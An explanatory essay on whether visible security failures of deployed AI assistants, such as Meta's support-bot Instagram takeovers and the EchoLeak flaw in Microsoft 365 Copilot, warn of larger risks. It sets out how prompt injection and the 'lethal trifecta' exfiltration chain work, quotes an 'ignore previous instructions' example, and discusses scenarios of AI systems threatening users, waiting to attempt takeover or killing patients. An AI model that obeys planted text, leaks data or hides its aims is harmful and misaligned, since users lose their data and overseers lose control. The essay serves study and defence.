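# Whether visible security failures in deployed AI systems are informative about larger future risks

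## What counts as a visible security failure, and what it might tell us

Companies have built AI systems into email, help desks, browsers and programming tools. Some of these systems have leaked data, followed instructions planted by strangers, or used access that nobody meant them to have. Such an event is a visible security failure if it becomes publicly known. Security researchers, AI companies and the organisations that buy AI products disagree about how much these failures reveal. Some see them as early warnings of much greater harm, while others see them as ordinary software faults that reveal little once the company has fixed them.

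People have interpreted a 2026 episode at Meta both ways. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in March the company announced an AI assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. From about 17 April, hackers used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. An attacker opened a support chat about the target's account and asked the assistant to send a verification code to the attacker's own email address, which it did. The attacker could then reset the password, which was enough to take over an account without two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the abuse lasted until early June and that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The hackers could read the direct messages in accounts they took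 over and see the owners' contact details and dates of birth.

Meta said in its breach notice that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug "in a separate code path" meant that nothing compared the address in the request with the address on file. If so, the chatbot hardly matters, since a plain web form connected to the same code would also have given the accounts away. Tangermann, by contrast, concluded that the exploit exposed security problems in AI chatbots generally, and grouped it with cases in which users had tricked chatbots into telling lies or chatbots had made up company policies.

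Meta had a stake in its own diagnosis, but the diagnosis is at least specific. Tangermann's list is looser, since a chatbot that invents a policy and one that sends a reset link to a thief may not share a cause. Meta's actions are perhaps the better guide. It disabled the assistant and removed the faulty code path, but it also began checking the chatbots on its other platforms, which would have had little point if it had been certain the fault was a one-off.

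### Incidents, near misses and tests

There is no settled vocabulary for such events, and the main disagreement is about harm that did not happen. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets the rules for a public archive of reported AI failures, defines an incident broadly, as an alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only cause. The guide counts a chatbot with authority to alter account credentials as an AI system even if the damage also depended on ordinary software, so Meta's defence would not exclude the Instagram case from the archive.

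In the guide, an event is near harm only if something outside the system prevented an injury, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard prevented the injury.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines incidents more narrowly. Its *Name it to tame it* requires actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes near misses, but notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield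 and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split, with most policy definitions, including the one in the EU's AI Act, requiring that harm has occurred.

How a security failure is counted depends on which definitions are used. Aim Security, a security company, found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. One email could make Copilot hand over internal files without the recipient clicking anything. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. EchoLeak best fits the OECD's definition of a hazard. Under the broad definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, it seems to be a near miss, and therefore an incident. The AI Incident Database, despite its breadth, by default excludes proof-of-concept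 attacks that harmed nobody, and classifies such a vulnerability as an "issue".

In the plainest usage, an "incident" is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a "near miss" is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A "warning shot" is a limited failure that people take, or should take, as evidence of a larger danger. A "fire alarm" is a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act on a danger at once, however strong or weak the signal is as evidence. An event can be one of these last two without being the other. For example, specialists might learn a great deal from a leak that moves nobody else to act, or a frightening accident might prompt everyone to act even though it reveals little.

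Participants in the debate cite failures in developers' own tests as well as failures of products in use, and the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A failure in a deployed product involves real permissions and real users' data, and often a real attacker, so it shows that such a failure can happen outside a laboratory. But outsiders seldom know how many other sessions went well. Testers can repeat a trial and count every outcome, but they choose the conditions, sometimes to provoke bad behaviour, and the behaviour may not appear without those conditions.

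Rule-writers are wary of tests for that reason. By default, Atherton and McGregor exclude model errors that are confined to testing and have no consequential use. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, counts certain cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the law excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. EchoLeak falls between the two kinds. Researchers staged the attack, but against a product that companies were already using, with Microsoft's protections in place.

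### Why a language model cannot keep instructions and data apart

EchoLeak used prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an AI system reads and the system treats that text as an instruction. This is possible because a large language model, the kind of system underneath Copilot and ChatGPT, receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token. When a user asks for a summary of an email, the surrounding software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into that single sequence. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, but the marks are also tokens, and no built-in mechanism stops the model from following an instruction because it came from the email.

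In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how prompt injection differs from an older fault that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, which a language model does not do. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model may well do so.

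Developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, label outside text as data, and run attack detectors. These defences make attacks less likely to succeed but don't create a firm boundary between instructions and data, and David C thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is scornful of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. Repeated attempts can get past such products. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent twenty differently worded emails would have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better.

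Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, separates it from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into something its maker has forbidden, such as giving a recipe for napalm. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, while the victim of a prompt injection is usually a user who made an innocent request. The Instagram takeovers fit neither description well, since the attackers planted no text for the assistant to find and, as far as the reports show, simply asked. They are closer to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges persuades to act for them. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, so on his view prompt injection and the Instagram failure are related.

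The damage a confused model can do depends on what it can access, so the potential damage has grown with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A mail assistant can easily have all three. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks an ordinary question, the assistant reads the email while looking for an answer. It then follows the instructions, searches the user's files, and puts what it finds into a web address that points to the attacker's server. When the user's browser loads an image from that address, the request sends the data to the attacker.

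This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three powers. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without untrusted content the attacker can't plant instructions, and without an outward channel the attacker can't receive the data. But each power is also a reason people want the product, and outward channels are hard to list in full, because a link the user might click can carry data out as well as an image can. An agent that lacks one of the powers can still do other kinds of harm, for example by obeying a planted instruction to delete files, which doesn't require sending anything out.

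According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all of the reported cases, usually by closing the channel through which the data escaped. The model remained just as likely to follow planted text. Calling a case "fixed" can therefore be misleading, because the reported attack no longer works but the weakness behind it remains.

### Three inferences that people run together

Someone who calls a failure a warning may mean that the same product has other hidden faults, that the whole class of similar products shares the weakness, or that future, more capable systems will cause catastrophic harm. These inferences need different premises, and one event can be strong evidence of more faults in the product but very weak evidence of future catastrophe.

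Inferring from one failure that the same product has other faults requires the least support. It needs only some reason to think that whatever let this fault through has let others through, and Copilot is a fair example. In December 2026, eighteen months after EchoLeak became public, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to steal data from Copilot with an email that the victim never has to click. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they came from the same research team, that each used a different way to get the data out, and that Microsoft had patched all of them with no known exploitation. Anyone who had concluded in June 2025 that Copilot probably had more faults of this kind would have been right. The example makes the inference look somewhat stronger than it is, since researchers return to products where they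 have already found something, and an equally intense search might turn up faults in a rival product too.

A failure in one product is evidence about the whole class only if the products have a common cause of failure, a shared weakness that can produce both small failures and large ones. There is a good case that prompt injection meets this condition, because its mechanism is common to language models. Willison listed seventeen products from about ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated data theft by prompt injection between April 2023 and June 2025. In August 2026 a further report, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026), described a flaw, since fixed, that let one crafted link make Atlassian's assistant send out company data.

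If Meta's diagnosis is correct, the Instagram failure happened because Meta's code didn't compare two email addresses, and it is much weaker evidence about the class. At most it suggests that companies in a hurry give assistants authority before anyone has checked the systems behind them, and that claim would need evidence from more than one company. The strength of this inference therefore depends on the cause of the failure, and the people who announce causes tend to have a stake. Meta and Microsoft gain from a narrow explanation. Aim Security sells protection for agents, so it gains from a broad one, and its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that EchoLeak stemmed from a basic design flaw in agents generally. Gruss's claim is still well supported, because the mechanism is open to inspection and other people have reproduced it elsewhere.

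To infer catastrophe from a small failure, one must also assume that the weakness will survive into much more capable systems, that people will give those systems control over things that matter on a large scale, that other safeguards will fail, and that the catastrophe will come through the weakness the failure exposed. The history of SQL injection bears on the first assumption, because visible failures helped get that weakness fixed. David C recalls that programmers had known of it since the 1990s, that attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases, and that a decade of breaches then pushed developers into safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection. The early failures support that forecast, which is of widespread and costly harm rather than catastrophe.

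How much a failure tells us also depends on how the feared catastrophe would happen. If the fear is that an attacker will hijack an agent in charge of a power grid, then a hijacked mail assistant is a smaller case of the same failure, and the open questions are about scale and safeguards. But in many of the worst scenarios in the AI safety literature, a capable system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and resists correction. An assistant that forwards confidential files because of instructions in an email has been too obedient, and has shown no sign of having aims of its own. Its failure bears on those scenarios only indirectly, as evidence that companies release systems whose behaviour they cannot fully control.

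## The argument that there will be no fire alarm, and the replies

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, published an essay arguing that no event would ever make it clear to everyone that it was time to act on those dangers. The essay is about whether the world would notice the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. People still cite it when an AI product fails in public and little changes afterwards, but the argument needs adapting before it applies to leaks and hijacked assistants, and part of it doesn't carry over.

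### Smoke, alarms and embarrassment

The essay takes its central image from a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) gave students questionnaires and, a few minutes later, let white smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students shared the room, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even though it grew thick enough to make them cough. Only 10% of students reported it when they sat with two actors who had been told to look unconcerned.

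Groups reported the smoke much less often than the result for students alone would predict. If each of the three students had been as likely to report it as a student alone, and had decided independently, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, groups were also slower to notice the smoke. The first person in a group took more than twenty seconds, compared with about five for a student alone. Eight groups is a small sample, but *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) refers to many studies in which the presence of other people made an individual less likely to help.

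Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student hides their worry and glances at the others, who are hiding theirs, so everyone looks calm. He adds that a fire alarm is poor evidence of fire, and that he could not remember ever leaving a building for one and finding a real fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence, yet people leave for an alarm when they would sit still in smoke. He concludes that an alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge: everyone knows that it has sounded, and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

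The experiment supports this less firmly than the essay suggests. In *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) notes that Latané and Darley themselves leaned towards a different explanation, that people who see others relaxed fail to interpret the smoke as dangerous. The students who stayed in the room likewise said they had taken it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They also denied having paid much attention to the others. People don't reliably report their own embarrassment, so this doesn't refute Yudkowsky. But in an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who overheard a seizure were slower to help when they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see how they reacted. Fear of looking foolish is unlikely to fully explain that delay. If the presence of others changes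 what people believe as well as what they dare to do, an alarm helps partly by informing them, and better evidence about AI could help in the same way.

### Why no AI event would do the same

In 2017 some researchers said that AGI was too far off for safety work to be useful, and that they would start when it was nearer. Yudkowsky thought they were implicitly waiting for a fire alarm. He expected them to wait forever, first because experts are bad at seeing a breakthrough coming, even their own. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Someone outside the leading project knows less than Wright or Fermi did, so their sense that AGI is remote is very weak evidence that it is. Researchers also judge how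 far off AGI is by how hard their work feels with current tools, but the tools keep improving. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

He also doubted that confident forecasts were based on any model. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very distant, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers, one of which was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. He cited a survey of 352 researchers as well. Their forecast for when machines could fully automate every occupation reached 50% only after 121 years. But a randomly chosen subset was asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and that forecast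 reached 50% at 44 years. One reader pointed out that the first group had already been asked about a series of particular occupations, which may have pushed their last answer later. Even so, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on how the question is asked are too unreliable to plan around.

For incidents, the most important part of the argument is the claim that every sign will be open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had supposed. People can discount any later milestone in the same way. Yudkowsky took the success of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, as a real sign of progress towards more general methods, but he accepted that others could read it as they had read Deep Blue. He expected warning signs,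 perhaps many, but never a moment when everyone agreed. He concluded that people should act on the evidence they already had, because they would continue to feel unsure.

Events since then have partly tested the prediction. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics reassuring themselves, even when AGI was very near, that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. ChatGPT took away most of that reassurance from late 2022. It frightened many people and prompted a rush of policy-making, but it did not bring agreement about how near AGI was or what to do. The lack of agreement fits his claim that there would be no alarm, but the fear and policy-making fit less well with his further claim that opinion would stay roughly where it was until shortly before AGI.

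### From the arrival of AGI to security incidents

The essay mentions computer security twice, and neither passage treats a breach as a warning. In one, Yudkowsky mocks people who change the subject from human extinction to the security of self-driving cars. In the other, he states what he calls the law of continued failure, using the example of a country that lets a nine-digit number serve as the password to everyone's bank accounts. He says such a country is not competent enough to correct course after thieves expose a hundred million of those numbers, because a country that competent would not have made the mistake.

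Other writers soon stretched the idea to cover harmful events. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant people much more worried about existential risk from AI. *AI fire alarm scenarios* estimates the chance that each of several possible disasters would work as a fire alarm. It gives a 10% chance for malicious software that spreads further than its makers intended, and a 60% chance that such software would cause major damage without focusing alarm on AI, because people would mostly blame whoever wrote it. In the discussion of *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, one commenter objected to this broader usage, quoting Yudkowsky and arguing that such events are at best smoke.

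Extending the fire alarm argument to security failures changes its claim, because a milestone such as AlphaGo is evidence about when AGI will come, while a hijacked mail assistant is evidence about how well companies control what they have already built. Embarrassment also matters less, because security researchers report flaws for a living, and nobody at Microsoft had to worry about looking panicky when the company patched EchoLeak. It becomes a concern only when someone draws a larger conclusion, for example that companies should stop giving such assistants access to mail. The fire alarm argument therefore applies to the step from the reported fault to the general danger.

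### The case for taking incidents as signals

People who infer larger future risks from visible security failures usually rely on three premises. The first two are familiar from prompt injection. Products share weaknesses, and companies keep expanding what those products can access, so a trick that now compromises some of a firm's files could later compromise its payments or live systems. The third is that weak AI systems fail clumsily and in the open before anyone builds strong ones.

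Early writers on AI safety often denied this last premise and expected things to go from apparently fine to lost with little in between. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this expectation looks weaker now. Current systems are very strong in some areas and poor in others, so a system might overestimate its abilities and fail at something ambitious. Developers also keep retraining their models, so a model that had its own aims and expected retraining to change them would have a reason to act before it was ready.

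It is reasonable to expect early, visible failures from attackers hijacking AI systems, because thieves exploit a weakness as soon as it is profitable. An AI system with its own aims might achieve them better by waiting, so a series of data thefts provides little evidence about the likelihood of an AI takeover.

Kokotajlo turned the waiting problem into a general objection. He thought there was only a "very narrow range" of ability between a system too weak to do frightening damage and one too capable to fail if it tried to take over. A system in that range would probably realise it was there and wait. His example of a real warning shot was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world but succeeds only in North Korea. He put the probability at about 5% for a scenario in which a system with little to gain by waiting attempts a takeover with a 1% chance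 of success and partly succeeds.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied by asking whether the narrow range exists for humans, since hardly anyone can take over a country but plenty of people can kill or terrify. He expected AI systems to fail on a large scale in ways that look malicious, such as embezzling from employers or threatening users, and to cause regular scandals. He saw only a 10 to 20% chance of a future in which every AI wants to take over and the only frightening thing anyone sees is a failed takeover. Much of the dispute was about what counts as a warning shot. Kokotajlo counted only single events that change the minds of more than half of all sceptics, and Christiano remarked that COVID-19 would probably not be a warning shot for pandemics by that definition. Kokotajlo accepted that smaller events could persuade, say, a tenth of sceptics, and that a series of minor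 events could have the same effect as a single big one and was much more likely.

So the objection holds against spectacular failed takeovers but has little force against scandals or security failures. Christiano also suggests that developers will gradually eliminate the clumsy failures, because these make the product harder to sell, and may be left with only those in which a system behaves well until it can turn against its operators. The early failures would then have served as a warning only to the extent that people had been willing to generalise from them.

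### Whether anyone would recognise a warning

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks people generalise from AI failures only when they are already inclined to. He was writing about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023. Some observers were alarmed. Others, including the executive responsible for the chatbot, treated the outbursts as bugs to patch, and people soon set them to music. Gwern argues that people have to infer that an event is a warning shot and cannot simply observe it. By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone who wants to can call the event a minor fault. Saying "I will worry when there is a warning shot" therefore means little more than "I will be convinced by whatever convinces me". The threats were funny because everyone knew Sydney could not carry them out, and Gwern expects most early failures to look similarly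 amateurish.

Gwern would predict the conflicting interpretations of the Instagram takeovers. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said that an escalating series of AI disasters, ending with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage, would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.25%. Their answer could reflect stubbornness, or a fair judgement that such disasters and human extinction would have different causes.

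The circularity disappears if people say beforehand what would change their minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests negotiating in advance which events everyone will accept as tipping points. Grace recommends that individuals also decide in advance what would change their minds, so they can at least notice when their standards slip. Gwern's point is also about persuasion, but an event can be good evidence even if it persuades nobody, and EchoLeak was informative whether or not anyone outside the field cared.

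Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, agrees that the meaning of an event isn't obvious from the event alone. She argues that it serves as a warning only to people who already have a picture of the world in which it means something. She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have moved on, and some of those still listening start a debate about end-of-life care. Elmore saw ChatGPT as a warning because she already knew the arguments about whether a machine could master language, and within months of its release she had left her job in another field to campaign. She therefore wants activists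 to spend their time preparing the public, and thinks it callous to hope for a disaster.

Some of Elmore's readers thought she was too dismissive of sudden political openings. Political scientists have long studied how shocks allow stalled policies to pass, and campaigners who expect such openings might plan differently from those who expect slow, steady work. Elmore replied that she didn't object to using the openings, only to counting on them without doing the groundwork. Another reader questioned the emphasis on public opinion. He argued that accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers a real failure to examine, as crash investigators do with aircraft, and that this benefit doesn't depend on a change in public opinion.

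Elmore doesn't discuss a drawback of having a prepared audience. People who have learned to see AI danger in events are more likely to recognize a real warning, but they will also see danger in some events that don't involve it, such as a failure caused only by a missing check on an email address.

The engineering reply depends on investigators being able to find the cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that with AI they cannot. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line and redesign the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare and never learns what went wrong inside. This is largely fair as a description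 of models, but less so of security failures, where much of the fault lies in ordinary software and permissions that engineers can inspect. For example, engineers can see, without understanding the inside of a language model, that an assistant should not be able to send private files to a stranger's server.

### COVID-19 as a test of governments

Soares argued in 2022 that governments would respond badly even to a warning that people understood, and that COVID-19 had shown this. In early 2021 he had urged people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Few researchers do it, no large industry depends on it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. If governments could not restrict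 that research, he reasoned, they would not restrict AI, where the commercial pressure is enormous and the argument for danger is more abstract. By his account, the effort achieved approximately nothing. *If Anyone Builds It* reported in August 2025 that such research continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

Commenters offered counter-examples. Governments had acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, dealt with the Y2K bug (a software flaw that people feared would make computers fail at the turn of the millennium), set up programmes to track asteroids, and secured Soviet nuclear weapons under the American Nunn-Lugar programme. One commenter who had followed British policy during the pandemic found it surprisingly easy to influence. Another pointed out that campaigns for major laws usually take six to ten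 years, so two years of failure proved little. A further reply was that governments are large and uneven, and can handle a harder problem well after bungling an easier one.

A defender of Soares answered that AGI is a much harder problem than any on the list, so governments would have to perform better than they ever had, and that the pandemic was the best chance to show that anyone could make them do so. This is a reasonable point about AGI, but it matters less for security failures. Governments and companies already know how to adopt the kinds of measures at issue there, such as breach notification or limits on what an agent may access.

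The counter-examples also support different conclusions. Governments and companies spent money on preventing a Y2K disaster without first suffering one, which shows that institutions can act without a warning shot, at least when the deadline is fixed and engineers agree on the repair. The 2001 attacks did produce an immense response, but *If Anyone Builds It* cites them to show that people with a plan ready decide where the political response to a shock is directed. The United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

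### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, disputes that people need an alarm. She argues that literal fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky says. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that alarms save lives mostly by alerting people to a fire they hadn't noticed, often because they were asleep. In schools and dormitories, alarms also work because someone in authority will make trouble for anyone who stays.

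She acknowledges that her evidence on this is thin: videos, news stories and a month of tweets. Her examples that don't involve building fires are better. At first, only a few scientists saw a danger in recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. Their concern grew until they held a conference on it at Asilomar, though colleagues opposed them to the end. A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and national bans followed. She knows of no single event that settled the matter for everyone in either case. A few people risked looking silly by raising a concern, others checked it, and it became easier for the next person to agree. She grants that fear of embarrassment slows this process but says it does not stop it.

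One reader objected that Grace had shown only that alarms are rare, and that this might be very bad news. COVID-19, the Chernobyl meltdown and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger all happened in a world that relied on gradually accumulating concern. The objection has weight because Grace's list contains mostly cases in which concern did build up, and she herself says that the process does not look obviously equal to the challenge of AI. But on her account, an incident no longer has to convince everyone at once, because a worried employee can cite it alongside other evidence. Evidence that others can check, such as a documented flaw in a named product, is especially useful for this because the employee doesn't have to rely on their own unease.

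Grace adds that people had to design fire alarms, by choosing how much smoke would set off the siren and drilling everyone in what to do. She proposes building the equivalent for AI, by choosing measurable thresholds ahead of time and getting people in authority to agree on the precautions each would trigger. Because the precautions are agreed in advance, nobody has to look frightened in order to take them.

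Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take an even less dramatic view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but over decades, because organisations adapt slowly. They expect accidents and misuse, as with any technology, and recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and being able to recover from them. Many of the defences they favour lie outside the model. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or phishing for passwords, so it makes more sense to rely on mail filters and other existing protections against phishing.

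On this view, a data leak is a reason to fix permissions and report the incident properly, and nobody has to decide first whether it foreshadows a catastrophe. That seems right for most security failures. The disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether there will always be a chance to recover. He and Soares think a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, would leave people no second chance. If so, a society could become very good at handling ordinary AI accidents and still be unprepared for such a system.

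### Eight tests for a warning shot

A 2026 analysis on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, tries to assess warning shots against specific criteria instead of relying on general optimism or pessimism. It starts from the view that superintelligence would kill everyone and that governments should halt the development of more capable general AI. It counts a warning shot as successful if it leads to effective action of that kind. It applies seven of its eight criteria to several imagined disasters, omitting the last because it depends little on the event itself. The category closest to visible security failures is an attack on critical infrastructure in which AI plays a material part.

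| Criterion | What it requires | How an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure fares |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible on present knowledge | Well: such attacks happened before capable AI agents existed, and agents have since carried out intrusions |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Fairly well, since the ingredients are already here |
| Visceral | People notice it and feel it | Well, because the category covers only attacks that disrupt essential services |
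| Sudden | Its effects arrive in a short time | Doubtful: a slow rise in attacks may come to seem normal |
| Unexpected | It lies outside what the audience thought plausible | Poorly, unless the harm or the AI's contribution is extraordinary |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Fairly well, especially where an agent acted on its own |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Poorly: the likely response is more AI for defence |
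| Response availability | A workable policy is ready, with advocates in position | Not assessed |

Two older attacks show that a failure becomes visceral when it disrupts daily life, and that its technical depth hardly matters. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The operation was technically sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the resulting queues at petrol stations drew in the White House. By that standard EchoLeak could not have alarmed the public, because it exposed a weakness basic to how AI assistants work but disrupted nobody's day.

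If an event must be unexpected to count as a fire alarm, accurate forecasts make it less likely to qualify. Experts have predicted AI-assisted attacks for years, and films have shown them for longer, so fewer people will be shocked when one comes. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. Investigators had not confirmed any role for AI when the analysis appeared, but it already treated more such attacks as something to expect.

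Backlash is the hardest criterion to meet. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used its Claude Code agent to carry out most of a hacking campaign, the company argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. According to the analysis, that argument will probably prevail unless the damage becomes so severe and persistent that people stop believing in AI-aided defence. In an international crisis, people might also blame the country behind the attack rather than the technology it used. The other imagined disasters might not provoke a backlash either. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped to create a pandemic, and armies that see AI work well in war tend to want more of it. Its conclusion is that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that governments should not wait for one.

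That verdict rests largely on the criterion of backlash, which depends on what one wants to happen. The analysis counts it as a failure if an attack leads society to strengthen its defences and carry on developing AI, an outcome Narayanan and Kapoor would call a success.

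## How much one incident should change a belief

A security failure is evidence for a hypothesis only if it was more probable with the hypothesis true than with it false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs, makes this precise. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

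odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a company considering an AI assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the product has a structural flaw, meaning a weakness in its design that no single patch would remove. It estimates that a flawed product has a 60% chance of a public failure within a year and a sound product has a 20% chance, so a failure is three times as likely if the product is flawed. Out of 1,000 such products, 100 would be flawed and 60 of those would fail, while 900 would be sound and 180 of those would fail. If the company's product fails, the probability that it is flawed therefore rises from 10% to 60 out of 240, or 25%. The product is still probably sound, because sound products are so much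 more common. Whether 25% is too high to accept depends on how much harm a leak would do.

Now suppose that nearly every product of this kind fails in public within a year, with probability 0.95 if it is flawed and 0.90 if it is sound. The ratio is then about 1.06, and a failure raises the belief that the product is flawed only from 10% to about 10.5%. The best argument that isolated incidents carry little information is therefore that well-designed products fail in public about as often as badly designed ones. This argument works without showing that the failure was minor or that the vendor fixed it properly.

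Anyone who accepts that argument should treat a year without a public failure as evidence that a product is sound. In the second case, only 5 of the 100 flawed products and 90 of the 900 sound ones would get through the year without a public failure, so a clean year should lower the belief that a product is flawed from 10% to about 5.3%. A clean year has the same effect in the first case, where 40 flawed products and 720 sound ones would get through.

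People might barely react to an incident because they consider it weak evidence or because their estimate of the risk was already very low, and the rule also separates these two reasons. The sceptics whose estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of AI disasters are applying a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which would move someone who started at 25% to about 45%. Their final estimate is low mostly because their starting estimate is, and an argument about what disasters prove would not address that. Evidence can't change a person's estimate only if it starts at exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

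### What makes a failure more or less informative

The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 reflect only the fact that some failure became public. People usually learn more than that, and the details can change the ratio a lot. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the cause of the failure matters much more than the fact that there was one. Suppose half of the failures in flawed products come from planted instructions that the assistant follows and half from an ordinary misconfiguration, while in sound products only one in ten comes from planted instructions and the rest from misconfiguration. A failure caused by planted instructions then has a probability of 0.30 if the product is flawed and 0.02 if it is sound, a ratio of 15, which raises the belief from 10% to 62.5%. A misconfiguration has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.18, which raise the belief only to about 16%.

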